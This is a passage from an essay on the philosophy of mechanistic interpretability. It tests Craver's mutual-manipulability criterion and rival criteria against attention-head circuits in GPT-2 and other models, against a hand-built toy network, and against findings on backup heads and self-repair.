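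## What it means to intervene on a network's behaviour

A researcher can change what a network does by changing the prompt, which leaves the network itself the same, or by training the network further until it no longer behaves as it did. Either could count as "changing the whole" in Craver's top-down test, and the choice affects which heads pass.

### Retraining the network or changing its input

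The most explicit case for retraining is in *The Neuroscience Lens*, a page last updated in May 2026 on Mechanistic Validity, a website about how to evaluate claims about circuits. The page says that ablation is only the bottom-up half of Craver's criterion, and that the top-down half is to train the behaviour away and see whether the component changes. In its example, which uses the indirect-object circuit, we would fine-tune GPT-2 small (train it further on a small set of examples) until it no longer prefers "Mary" to "John", then check whether the name-mover heads have lost the structure that lets them copy names. The page says this kind of test is rare, but that constitutive relevance requires it.

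A different page of Mechanistic Validity explains the top-down half as intervening on the behaviour "by changing inputs". This test is common, because researchers run it whenever they record a head on two contrasting prompts.

The site lists no authors, and some of its details are wrong. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the indirect-object circuit states that Wang and colleagues reported no stimulation experiment, but they made the model answer "John" by replacing the outputs of four heads. The site therefore deserves modest weight as an authority, though its proposal is worth considering on its merits.

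Changing the input is closer to what Craver meant than retraining the network. In Craver's examples, researchers put a rat in a maze and record from its brain, without first training it to lose its spatial memory. The criterion also concerns what a part does, whereas "copying structure" is a property of a head's weights. A head can keep this structure and still stop copying "Mary" because it no longer attends to the name.

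Baumgartner and Casini object that only something like rewiring the worm's brain would change the phenomenon itself. Retraining answers this objection because fine-tuning rewires a network in roughly this sense.

Mechanistic Validity also states the criterion with "if and only if", the strong version that Craver and colleagues reject. That version can contradict one of the site's own examples. Ablating the residual stream at a token position before the first layer disrupts everything the model does there, so the site concludes that this position doesn't belong to any particular circuit. But the vector at that position also changes whenever the word there changes. If changing the input is enough for the top-down test, the position passes both tests, so by the "if and only if" criterion it is a component of the indirect-object circuit.

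### Whether ablation is a weak test

Mechanistic Validity gives a further reason not to rely on ablation alone. It argues that a lesion in biology causes a permanent deficit in a system that cannot adapt, whereas ablation in a network is instantaneous, so the model has no chance to recalibrate around the missing component. Performance may then drop because the model cannot route around the damage, even if the component is replaceable.

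As stated, this is not a difference between brains and networks, since neither is said to adapt. The claim about biology is also inaccurate, because animals often recover some function after an injury, and one kidney can do the work of two. The same page lists an opposing effect, in which other components can immediately compensate for an ablated one and make it look less important than it was.

Constitutive relevance does not require a component to be irreplaceable. A network might learn to complete the sentence without its name movers after enough further training, but that would not show that the name movers contributed nothing before. Ablation is still an incomplete test because a part can be necessary without belonging to the mechanism, like the heart in Craver's example.

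### Coordinated strategies without a criterion

In the philosophical paper *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. Individual methods can explain particular outputs, but to learn how a system works as a whole, researchers have to coordinate several methods and combine their evidence. They should divide the system's behaviour into sub-functions, assign these to parts of the network, and test the assignments by experiment.

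Their main example is curve detection in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues generated images that maximised the activity of individual neurons, and grouped the neurons by what they seemed to detect. They then traced the connections of the curve detectors back through five layers, a circuit with about 50,000 parameters. The curve detectors might have been detecting a few particular curved objects, so the researchers showed them artificial curves and found that the neurons' responses didn't depend on fill or colour. One of the researchers also set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same algorithm, and its responses closely resembled the original's.

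Showing a neuron different curves is a top-down experiment if changing the input counts as intervening on the network's behaviour. Building the circuit by hand is closer to a bottom-up experiment, since it shows that parts organised in this way can detect curves. Nobody in this example trained the original network to stop detecting curves and then examined its neurons.

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, calls the same strategy decomposition, localisation and recomposition, and adds an example from a small language model. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 "features", each a pattern of activity across neurons. Activating particular features changed the model's behaviour predictably. Rabiza also considers whether a network, which exists as a series of matrix operations, is a mechanism, and proposes that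 descriptions of networks are "mechanism sketches", which leave out the hardware but still identify parts and their functions.

Both papers cite Craver's 2007 book, and Rabiza reproduces its diagram of a mechanism, but neither mentions mutual manipulability. Coordinating several methods makes a result more robust, but it doesn't settle what researchers should conclude about an attention head when the methods disagree.

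### Why changing the prompt is too easy

Almost any change to a prompt's wording changes the activity of almost every head at least slightly. Makou and colleagues also mention "multifunction" heads, which run different algorithms depending on the text. If a head can pass the top-down test because one change of prompt alters both its activity and the network's behaviour, the test excludes very little.

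Researchers can make the test stricter by changing only what elicits the behaviour. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) uses this design to find the parts responsible for behaviours added by fine-tuning, such as refusing a request. Each prompt that elicits the behaviour is paired with a control, the same prompt without the eliciting element. The method scores parts by how much they account for the difference between the two, then uses separate prompts to decide which parts belong to the circuit, so that a part cannot qualify by fitting peculiarities of the prompts used to score it.

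Even a well-matched pair of prompts leaves some ambiguity. Removing the repeated name from the sentence about Mary and John removes the reason to prefer "Mary", but it also removes a repetition that the model may track for other purposes. A head that serves one of those purposes would also respond to the change. Patching the head's output between the two prompts tests whether its response affects the choice of name.

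### What training changes

Fine-tuning alters the behaviour more directly, but it is a much less precise intervention. In its simplest form, training repeatedly adjusts every weight w according to

w → w − η ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss, a measure of how far the model's answers are from the desired ones, and η sets the size of the step. The derivative ∂L/∂w states how much a small change in this weight would change the loss.

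Training therefore changes the weights directly, and the behaviour changes as a result. It does not change the heads by changing the behaviour. Critics found every intervention on a whole to be fat-handed, meaning that it also acts on the parts directly, and training does this explicitly by updating their weights. So the top-down and bottom-up halves of the criterion are no longer independent evidence. In the simplest form of training, a head's weights change because changing them would affect the behaviour, and a bottom-up experiment is meant to test for that same effect.

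In practice, how far a weight moves during training isn't a reliable sign of its influence on the behaviour. Most researchers use the Adam optimiser or a variant, which divides each step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Weights that hardly matter to the behaviour can therefore move about as far as weights that matter a great deal. A researcher who only checks whether a head's weights have changed will find that nearly all of them have.

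### Training that improves a behaviour

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed comparison of one circuit across several models, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of what a text says about different things. Each prompt stated the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in box F", and then asked for the contents of one. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads for this task in the language model Llama-7B. They then ran the same heads, with all others ablated, in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

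| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, adjusting a small set of added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, adjusting the model's own weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.14, and random circuits of the same size scored 0.01 or less. In the two arithmetic models, the original circuit did better than the whole of Llama-7B. When Prakash and colleagues searched these two models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original 72. They also improved Llama-7B's performance by copying in activations from the circuit in the fine-tuned models, running both on the same prompt. They call this method cross-model activation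 patching.

The result fits the top-down half of the criterion because the capacity improved and so did what the circuit's heads delivered. But it doesn't show that training changed the heads themselves. The MLPs stayed in place throughout and may have passed better information to the heads. Arithmetic training must also have changed many abilities besides entity tracking.

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, using 6,360 sentences. The average logit difference between the right and the wrong name rose from 3.55 to 6.32 after one pass through the data, to 11.56 after three, and to 26.83 after a hundred. After three passes, heads new to the circuit contributed about 2.2 of the new circuit's 11.5 points, so the original heads accounted for most of the gain. One former backup head, 10.10, had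 begun to act as a name mover. The negative name movers had also become stronger, so a head can change along with a behaviour while working against it.

### Training that removes a behaviour

Chhabra and colleagues also came close to running the experiment that Mechanistic Validity describes, more than a year before the site's 2026 update. They made three corrupted versions of the training sentences. For "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to Rebecca", the changes were as follows:

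- The last name became a random one, so that Mark gave flowers to "Stephanie".
- The last name became the repeated one, so that Mark gave flowers to "Mark".
- The second "Mark" became a random name, so that "Tim" gave flowers to Rebecca.

With random final names, the name movers stopped copying the right name after three passes. But on a prompt about John and Mary, the model still ranked "Mary" first, with a logit of 21.70 against 21.40 for "Elizabeth", which was not in the prompt. Whether the behaviour had disappeared depends on how it is measured. The preference for Mary over other names was nearly gone, but a researcher who counted only the top answer would have found no change in behaviour, even though the heads had changed.

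Chhabra and colleagues traced the name movers' failure to the S-inhibition heads, which after training steered the name movers away from both names instead of only the repeated one. So the name movers' activity changed at least partly because of a change upstream. The researchers plotted how much head 9.9, a name mover, attends to each name against how strongly its output favours that name, but this plot can't show whether the head also lost its copying structure. If the head stops attending to "Mary", its output will stop favouring that name even if its weights could still copy it. Wang and colleagues' copying test would settle the question, because its result doesn't depend on where the head attends.

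Training on the repeated name had a larger effect. After five passes the logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06, so the model strongly preferred the wrong name. Head 9.9 now favoured the repeated name, and the negative name movers now suppressed it. Ablating the S-inhibition heads no longer made a significant difference. Chhabra and colleagues found the reversal of the negative name movers surprising, but it may have a simple explanation. If one head copies the name it attends to and another suppresses the name it attends to, redirecting both heads' attention from "Mary" to "John" would reverse both effects without changing what either head does with a name. Consistent with this, copying only the heads' attention patterns from the corrupted model into the original changed the original's answers, and the heads with the largest effects were mostly those already in the circuit.

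The third dataset produced no significant change in the circuit. The researchers had designed the dataset to disrupt the heads that detect repetition, but its sentences still ended with the right name, so they did not train the model to give a wrong one. The result is therefore weak evidence about those heads. It is more useful as a control, because it suggests that the changes in the other two experiments did not come simply from extra training on sentences of this kind.

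Finally, the researchers retrained the corrupted models on the original sentences. The behaviour returned, along with circuits much like the original, which recovered 95% and 96% of the models' performance. The heads failed and recovered along with the behaviour, which is better evidence than either change alone. But it doesn't show which of the two depends on the other, since training affected both each time.

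### Training that adds a behaviour

Researchers can also compare a model before and after it acquires an ability. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does this for models trained to reason at length before answering. It looks for "emergent" heads, which appear in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's, then sets the output of about 5 to 10 of them to zero and measures how much worse the model does on reasoning tasks. Of the studies considered here, this one comes closest to combining retraining with ablation of the same heads. Its weakness is that it sets each head's output to zero instead of to its average.

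A head that enters a circuit during training need not be new. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies how a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, affects a model's choice. In models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, it finds a small set of heads in the middle and late layers that attend to the cue and pass its information on. These heads already exist before the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and that training only tunes them. The evidence from before this training is weaker because it consists of attention patterns, and the researchers did not patch single heads in the untuned models. It shows that the heads already attended to the cue, but not that each one already influenced the answer.

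Circuits can also change while the behaviour stays much the same. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) presents a form of training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer connections, usually at comparable accuracy. A head might matter to the behaviour before such training and be dispensable afterwards, so a change in a head during training doesn't reliably indicate that the behaviour has changed. A circuit therefore describes a model at one stage of its training, and researchers who fine-tune a model can't assume their old list of heads still applies.

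### Comparing checkpoints

Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during its original training. Researchers can use these to see whether a behaviour and its supposed components appear together. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. Abilities developed fastest after similar amounts of text in models of different sizes, and name movers and other specialised attention heads also emerged at similar points.

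The pattern recurs across model sizes, which makes coincidence less likely. But a model learns a great deal between two checkpoints, and anything else it acquired at the same stage will also coincide with the behaviour. As with Craver's place cells, a common cause could explain the correlation, and here we know that training is one.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) uses such evidence more suitably, to pick out candidates for testing. It looks at how each head changes during training, screens the heads for selectivity, and leaves more demanding analyses for later. A head that changes when a behaviour appears is worth testing, whether or not it turns out to be a component.

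### Why an unchanged head may still be a component

Suppose a researcher trains only the last layer of GPT-2 small, keeping all the other weights fixed, until the model answers "John" instead of "Mary". The three name movers are in the two layers before the last. Later layers in a transformer don't affect earlier ones, so on any given prompt the name movers attend to the same words and write exactly the same vectors as before. The training has therefore removed the behaviour without changing the name movers.

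If a component must change when someone trains the behaviour away, the name movers were never components. That is clearly wrong, since they were carrying the name to the output before the last layer learned to override them. Under the wording that Craver and colleagues defend, failing only this test would leave the name movers' status undecided. NDC also avoids the mistake. The experiment shows that the name movers alone are not the whole mechanism, but they may belong to a larger set that includes parts of the last layer.

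Ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer, but it may end up with a similar solution. Prakash and colleagues cite a study by Jain and colleagues, who used small transformers with known algorithms and found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's existing capabilities. Much of the original machinery may also have survived in Chhabra and colleagues' corrupted models, which would explain their rapid recovery, though the study did find changes in the heads' activity.

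It helps to separate what a part does with its input from the input it receives. *TuCo* (2025) makes this separation for whole layers. Let x be the state of the residual stream when layer l of the fine-tuned model begins. The contribution of fine-tuning at that layer is

f_new(x, l) − f_old(x, l),

where f_new and f_old are what the fine-tuned and the original layer add to the stream. Both receive the same x, so any difference comes from the layer's own weights. The same subtraction works for a single head. In the example with the fixed layers, it gives zero for every name mover.

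### A protocol for the top-down test

A researcher could combine the two kinds of top-down experiment to test whether head 9.9 belongs to the mechanism for choosing "Mary".

1. Choose the measure of the behaviour, the threshold for a meaningful change and the prompts before looking at any results. Keep some prompts aside for the final test.
2. Record the head on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether one name occurs twice. As a control, record it on pairs that differ in something irrelevant, such as the place or the object. The head should respond clearly more to the repetition.
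3. Patch the head's output in both directions between the prompts of each pair, and do the same with random heads from the same layer. This is the bottom-up half, and it uses the same prompts as step 2.
4. Fine-tune several copies of the model, with different random orders of the data, on sentences that end with each of the two names equally often. This removes the preference without teaching the opposite one.
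5. Fine-tune further copies for the same number of steps on sentences that leave the preference intact, such as those about Tim. The original sentences would be a poor control, because they strengthen the behaviour.
6. Repeat step 4 with every layer after the head's own fixed. Training then can't hide the behaviour by overriding the head in a later layer.
7. Compare the head before and after training, both on the original prompts and when the old and new versions receive the same input. Run the copying test on both versions.
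8. Put the old head's output into the retrained model, and the new head's output into the original. If the old output restores some of the preference, the change in the head's output helped to remove it.
9. Retrain on the original sentences and check whether the head recovers along with the behaviour.

A change in the head counts only if it is larger than the changes in step 5. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each result when the preference has disappeared.

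| Head's output on the original prompts | Head's output when given the same input | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Training altered the head itself. Step 8 tests whether this affected the behaviour. |
| Changed | Unchanged | An earlier part now sends the head different information. |
| Unchanged | Changed | The head's new weights and its new input offset each other. |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Training removed the behaviour elsewhere. The head may still have been a component, so the verdict depends on steps 2 and 3. |

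Steps 2 and 3 decide whether the head was a component of the original model. The retraining steps cannot overturn a positive result from those steps, but they can show how the network lost the behaviour and whether the head was involved in the loss. On a small model, retraining also takes a manageable amount of compute. Chhabra and colleagues used 11 hours of GPU time for their fine-tuning and 50 for the experiments on the resulting models.

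## One small network judged by each criterion

When philosophers or researchers disagree about a head in a real model, the cause may be their criteria or may be something nobody has measured yet. A network small enough to calculate by hand removes the second possibility. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, recommends building toy networks that contain redundancy by design, so that researchers can check which methods find it. The one below takes an input x, which is either 0 or 1, and follows these rules:

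- h1 copies x.
- h2, in a later layer, equals x when h1 is 0. Otherwise it is 0.
- h3 copies x, but nothing later in the network reads it.
- h4 is always 1.
- The output is 1 when h1 + h2 + h4 is at least 2. Otherwise it is 0.

When x is 0, both h1 and h2 are 0, the sum is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, and the output is 0. When x is 1, h1 is 1 and keeps h2 at 0, so the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and the output is 1. The phenomenon to explain is that the output always equals the input.

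Each component resembles a part from an earlier example. h2 stays at 0 on both inputs and is a backup, like the heads that copy the name when the name movers are missing. h3 is a sterile effect, like blood flow in the brain. h4 is necessary but never varies, like the bottom bracket of a bicycle.

### Changing each component

Three experiments provide the evidence. The first sets x to 1, which normally makes the output 1, and sets a component to 0. The second sets x to 0, which normally makes the output 0, and adds 1 to a component. The third changes x from 0 to 1 and records the component's value. In each case the rest of the network runs normally, so h2 can respond to changes in h1.

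| Component | Output after setting it to 0 (x = 1) | Output after raising it by 1 (x = 0) | Its value as x goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 (no change) | 1 (changed) | 0 → 1 |
| h2 | 1 (no change) | 1 (changed) | 0 → 0 |
| h3 | 1 (no change) | 0 (no change) | 0 → 1 |
| h4 | 0 (changed) | 1 (changed) | 1 → 1 |

h1 and h3 have the same values on both inputs, so nobody could tell them apart just by watching the network. Raising them separates them. Setting them to 0 does not, because when h1 is 0, h2 takes the value of x, and the sum is still 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. If an experimenter sets both h1 and h2 to 0, the sum falls to 1 and the output to 0. The network needs one of the two, but it can do without either.

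Mueller discusses a puzzle about causation with the same structure. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but it would be odd to say the boulder caused the survival, since the hiker would have lived without it. In the network, disabling h1 corresponds to the boulder, h2 switching on to the ducking, and the output staying at 1 to the survival. The output depends on h2 once h1 is disabled, and h2 depends on h1, but with x at 1 the output doesn't depend on h1.

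Philosophers call this arrangement preemption, meaning that one cause produces the effect and stops another from producing it. According to Mueller, ablating components one at a time finds the first cause and misses the backup. In this network it misses both, because h2 replaces everything h1 contributed. Single ablations can find the first cause only if the backup compensates incompletely.

An experimenter can also hold h2 at 0 while setting h1 to 0, much as path patching freezes the other heads. The sum is then 1 and the output is 0. Holding h2 at 0 doesn't alter how the network normally works, because h2 is already 0 on both inputs. The result therefore shows that h1 normally carries the input to the output.

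### The verdicts of mutual manipulability

If changing x counts as intervening on the whole, h1 passes both of Craver's tests, because raising h1 changes the output and changing x changes h1. Ablating h1 leaves the output unchanged, but this does not count against h1, since one intervention on h1 that changes the output is enough.

The other three components each pass one test. h2 and h4 can change the output but don't respond to x, while h3 responds to x but can't change the output. The wording that Craver and colleagues defend leaves all three undecided, while requiring a component to pass both tests excludes all three.

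These undecided verdicts can't be due to missing evidence, because the rules above describe the network completely. In *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* (2011), Couch objected that Craver had explained how researchers establish that a part is relevant without explaining what relevance is. Craver and colleagues say that relevance is causal betweenness, which includes h1 and excludes h3, because h3 has no route to the output. Whether it includes h2 and h4 is less clear. h2 lies on a path from input to output, but nothing travels along that path while h1 is working. h4 doesn't depend on the input, although Craver and colleagues would presumably include it for the same reason as the bicycle's bracket.

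Whether h2 belongs to the mechanism also depends on whether the network is intact or damaged. If h1 is permanently disabled, h2 copies x and the output follows h2, so h2 passes both tests and belongs to the damaged network's mechanism.

h2 would also be relevant in the intact network if a small change to the wiring made it copy x regardless of h1. With x at 1, the sum would be 3, and removing either h1 or h2 would leave 2, which is still enough to keep the output on. With x at 0, raising either one would switch the output on. Both components would then pass both tests.

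This version is closer to the example of the kidneys, since both kidneys normally work at the same time. It also contains an OR gate, where either of two components is enough to activate a third, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call it in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They distinguish it from an AND gate, which needs both components, and an ADDER gate, where each component contributes separately to a total. In these terms, the original network requires h4 AND (h1 OR h2). Mutual manipulability treats a redundant part differently depending on whether it is always active or active only when another part fails, even if it could do the same work in both cases.

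### The verdicts of matched experiments

None of the four components satisfies all the conditions of MIE, including h1.

**h1** passes the excitation and activation tests, and the values match, because the experimenter raises it to 1 and it is also 1 when x is 1. It fails the inhibition test because h2 backs it up, so MIE is inconclusive. If the experimenter holds h2 at 0 throughout, h1 satisfies every condition. MIE neither requires nor forbids this precaution, which is easy to take only when the experimenter already knows where the backup is.

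**h2** fails the inhibition test because it is already 0, and the activation test because it is 0 when the input and output are both 1. Raising it to 1 switches the output on, but h2 is never 1 in the intact network, so the experiment also fails Matching.

**h3** passes only the activation test.

**h4** shouldn't pass, but only Matching excludes it. Setting h4 to 0 stops the output, and raising it to 2 produces the output without the input. It also meets the activation condition as written, because it is active when x and the output are both 1. A control recording with x at 0 would show that the input doesn't drive h4, but the written conditions don't require one. h4 fails Matching because it never takes the value 2 in normal operation, and at its usual value of 1 it can't produce the output while x is 0.

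Matching rejects the raised values of h2 and h4 for the same reason, but the raised value of h4 is more artificial. h2 reaches 1 by itself when h1 fails and x is 1, whereas no input or ablation elsewhere in the network makes h4 equal 2. Someone who wants to know what the network could do after damage has a reason to test h2 at 1, but no similar reason to test h4 at 2.

### The verdicts of No De-Coupling

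NDC excludes h3. It includes h1, provided that the phenomenon is the whole process from input to output. NDC requires a set of parts such that every cause of the phenomenon changes at least one of them. The set must contain h1, because setting h1 to 1 while x is 0 changes the output without changing the other three components. The set never needs h3, because changing h3 has no effect on the output, and any change of x that affects the output also changes h1 or, if h1 is held at 0, h2. Since the set must also be minimal, it leaves out h3.

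If we describe the phenomenon more narrowly, as the output being 1, h1 acts before the phenomenon begins, so it fails the parthood condition and is a cause of the phenomenon rather than a constituent.

Even when the phenomenon is the whole process, the status of h2 and h4 depends on what that process includes. If it includes whatever the network does when someone tampers with it, both belong in the set with h1, because setting h2 to 1 or h4 to 0 can change the output without affecting any other component. If it includes only normal operation, and we consider only changes that keep every component at values it normally takes, then h2 stays at 0, h4 stays at 1, and h1 alone forms a complete set.

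Baumgartner and Casini seem to have normal operation in mind when they exclude the bicycle's bracket. But breaking the bracket stops the bicycle and may damage no other part. If breaking it counts as a cause of the change in movement, the bracket belongs in the set. The four conditions of NDC do not settle which causes to admit.

### What circuit methods would find

Activation patching copies only values that occur on real inputs. Copying h1 from the run where x is 1 into the run where x is 0 switches the output on. Copying it in the other direction has no effect, because h2 compensates. h2 and h4 each have the same value in both runs, so patching can't change them, and patching h3 has no effect in either direction. Patching in both directions therefore finds only h1.

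Chen and colleagues show more generally that noising finds every member of an AND gate but not every member of an OR gate, and that denoising does the reverse. They recommend combining the two, which would find both members of an OR gate if both were active. But the combination can't find h2 in the original network, because the backup is off in both runs.

Mueller recommends a broader rule, under which a component belongs if ablating it weakens the behaviour or injecting activity into it produces the behaviour. This rule includes h1, h2 and h4, because it amounts to Craver's bottom-up test without the top-down one.

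An automated search can give different answers depending on where it starts. Chen and colleagues describe greedy methods, which remove connections one at a time and permanently discard any whose removal makes little difference. We can apply the same procedure to whole components, setting each to 0 while x is 1:

- If the search tries h2 first, removing it has no effect, so the search discards it. h1 is then indispensable, and the resulting circuit is h1 and h4.
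- If it tries h1 first, h2 switches on and preserves the output, so the search discards h1. h2 is then indispensable, and the resulting circuit is h2 and h4.

Both circuits give the right output for both inputs, so they are equally faithful, but the second depends on a component that is idle in the intact network. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would show that the first circuit is missing something, because removing h1 stops the output of that circuit but not of the full network.

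Chen and colleagues measure completeness differently, by how much performance falls when a circuit is removed from the network. By that measure, h4 alone would do as well as any larger circuit, since removing it stops the output. But h4 carries no information about x, so it can't explain why the output follows the input.

### Where the verdicts differ

The table uses the wording of mutual manipulability that Craver and colleagues defend. The phenomenon here is the whole process from input to output.

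| Component | Mutual manipulability | MIE | NDC | Patching in both directions | Ablating or injecting activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Relevant | No verdict | Constituent | Found | Found |
| h2 | Undecided | No verdict | Depends on whether tampering counts | Not found | Found |
| h3 | Undecided | No verdict | Not a constituent | Not found | Not found |
| h4 | Undecided | No verdict | Depends on whether tampering counts | Not found | Found |

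The rows for h1 and h2 raise the problem of redundancy, which is whether a part still belongs to the mechanism if the network can do without it, and whether its idle replacement belongs too. The values 1 for h2 and 2 for h4 raise a separate dispute about whether an effect counts as evidence if the experimenter had to use an artificial value to produce it.

People would still disagree about h4 even if everyone agreed to use only natural values, because some want a mechanism to include everything it needs and others want only the parts that respond to the input. The disagreement is harder to settle when several behaviours share a constant part. If this network had a second output that also required h4, removing h4 would disrupt both outputs, and the experiments above would give no reason to assign h4 to one mechanism rather than the other.

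## Backup heads and self-repair

GPT-2 small has heads that resemble h2, the component of the toy network that takes over when h1 fails. Wang and colleagues discovered them while checking that they had found every name mover. They expected the behaviour to collapse when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated their path-patching experiment on the ablated model, other heads now acted directly on the logits. They called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers.

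Before the ablation, four of the backup heads behave much like name movers. Of the others, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

If a component belongs to the computation only when removing it makes a difference, the three name movers barely qualify, although they were writing "Mary" to the output. The backups raise the opposite problem, because they make their main contribution only after an experimenter has damaged the model.

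### Direct and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same pattern in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then compared two measures of the layer's importance. Let y be the logit of the model's preferred answer, a the layer's normal output and ã the replacement:

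- **Total effect:** y(ã) − y(a), with all later layers free to respond.
- **Direct effect:** y(ã) − y(a), with every other component held at its original output.

The total effect minus the direct effect is the contribution of later layers responding to the replacement. Suppose a layer adds 2 to the logit of "baseball", but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.6. The direct effect is −2, the total effect is −0.6, and the later layers have restored 1.4, or 70% of the loss.

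McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information they need. Later layers compensated most when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the loss.

Two processes produced this response. In the first, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect, a later attention layer contributed more, as layer 20 did after layer 18 was ablated. In the second, late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs. Only the Hydra effect fits the word "backup", because a component that lowers an answer's score less has not taken over another component's function.

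Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables units and so trains the network to work without them. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still self-repairs, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may have contributed in GPT-2.

### How much a network repairs, and by what routes

Factual prompts and sentences about Mary and John test self-repair on only a narrow range of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes the repair more than made up for the ablated head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

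Part of the repair came from a fixed arithmetic step. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that measures its overall size. Components often write in similar directions, so ablating one tends to shrink the stream. The division then amplifies whatever is left. If S′ is the size after the ablation, and no later component responds, the change in the correct answer's logit is

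Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 15 and a head that contributed 0.5 of it. If the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been replaceable, yet no other component has done anything differently.

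Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that rescaling offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They also traced some repair to small sets of neurons that normally oppose a head's output. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. In the smaller Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt, and none was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

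### Compensation in the undamaged network

Two papers from the second half of 2026 revise this account by looking at what the compensating parts do before any ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that most compensation is the visible part of a dependence that was there all along. Removing a component is a single step, which can't distinguish a head that switches on in an emergency from one that always responds in proportion to its input. The study therefore weakened the signal from two name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, by degrees. On a scale called λ, 1 is the normal output, 0 is halfway to the output on a prompt with the names exchanged, and −1 is that other output. The proposed rule for a later head's contribution to the answer is

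contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants for the head. A head with a negative γ contributes more, or opposes the answer less, as the name movers' signal weakens.

Seven of ten heads in the two layers after these name movers followed the rule, all with a negative γ. A head that responded only to a failure would have stayed level and then jumped. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Much of the compensation in this example may therefore be one head suppressing "Mary" less because earlier heads are promoting "Mary" less.

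However, a straight line doesn't show that a backup contributes anything in the intact model. A head with an "own" value of 0.1 and a γ of −0.1 follows the rule perfectly and responds to the name movers at every λ, but it contributes nothing when λ is 1 and they work normally. For two of the published backups, 10.1 and 10.6, the slope was too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment also let the third name mover, 10.0, respond, so it didn't reproduce the original ablation.

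On a true-or-false task in four larger models, the same study found 52 neurons and similar units that worked against the main ones, and 16 that reinforced them. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response on this task. This doesn't refute the earlier figure of 30%, because swapping a signal for its opposite may not shrink the stream the way deleting it does.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary runs with no ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly cancel what the previous layer had written, and changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the strength of the next layer's correction. In the OLMo models, which have public training checkpoints, this pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger later. These results make self-repair look more like a side effect of how layers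 normally adjust to one another than a safeguard against failure. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup name movers.

### What single ablations miss

When researchers ablate heads one at a time, self-repair causes them to underestimate the main head, because other components restore part of what it contributed. They also overlook the backup head, because it contributes little while the main head is intact.

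Rushing and Nanda think researchers can still find circuits despite self-repair, because they only need to know whether a head matters. A few heads usually matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate of their effect leaves them near the top of the ranking. This is more reassuring for general text, where repair is incomplete, than for the indirect-object task, where the model recovered almost entirely.

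The problem with backups is harder to avoid. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that a completely dormant backup can have the same scores as an irrelevant component on every measure that uses only the component's normal activity, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. In the toy network, for example, h2 scores the same as a component that is always 0 and has no connection to the output.

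Gradient-based searches have a related weakness. Chen and colleagues showed that estimating the effect of noising from gradients finds neither component of an OR gate, in which either component alone is enough. They also found that OR gates in language models typically link backup paths for the same function.

### Measuring direct effects and ablating heads together

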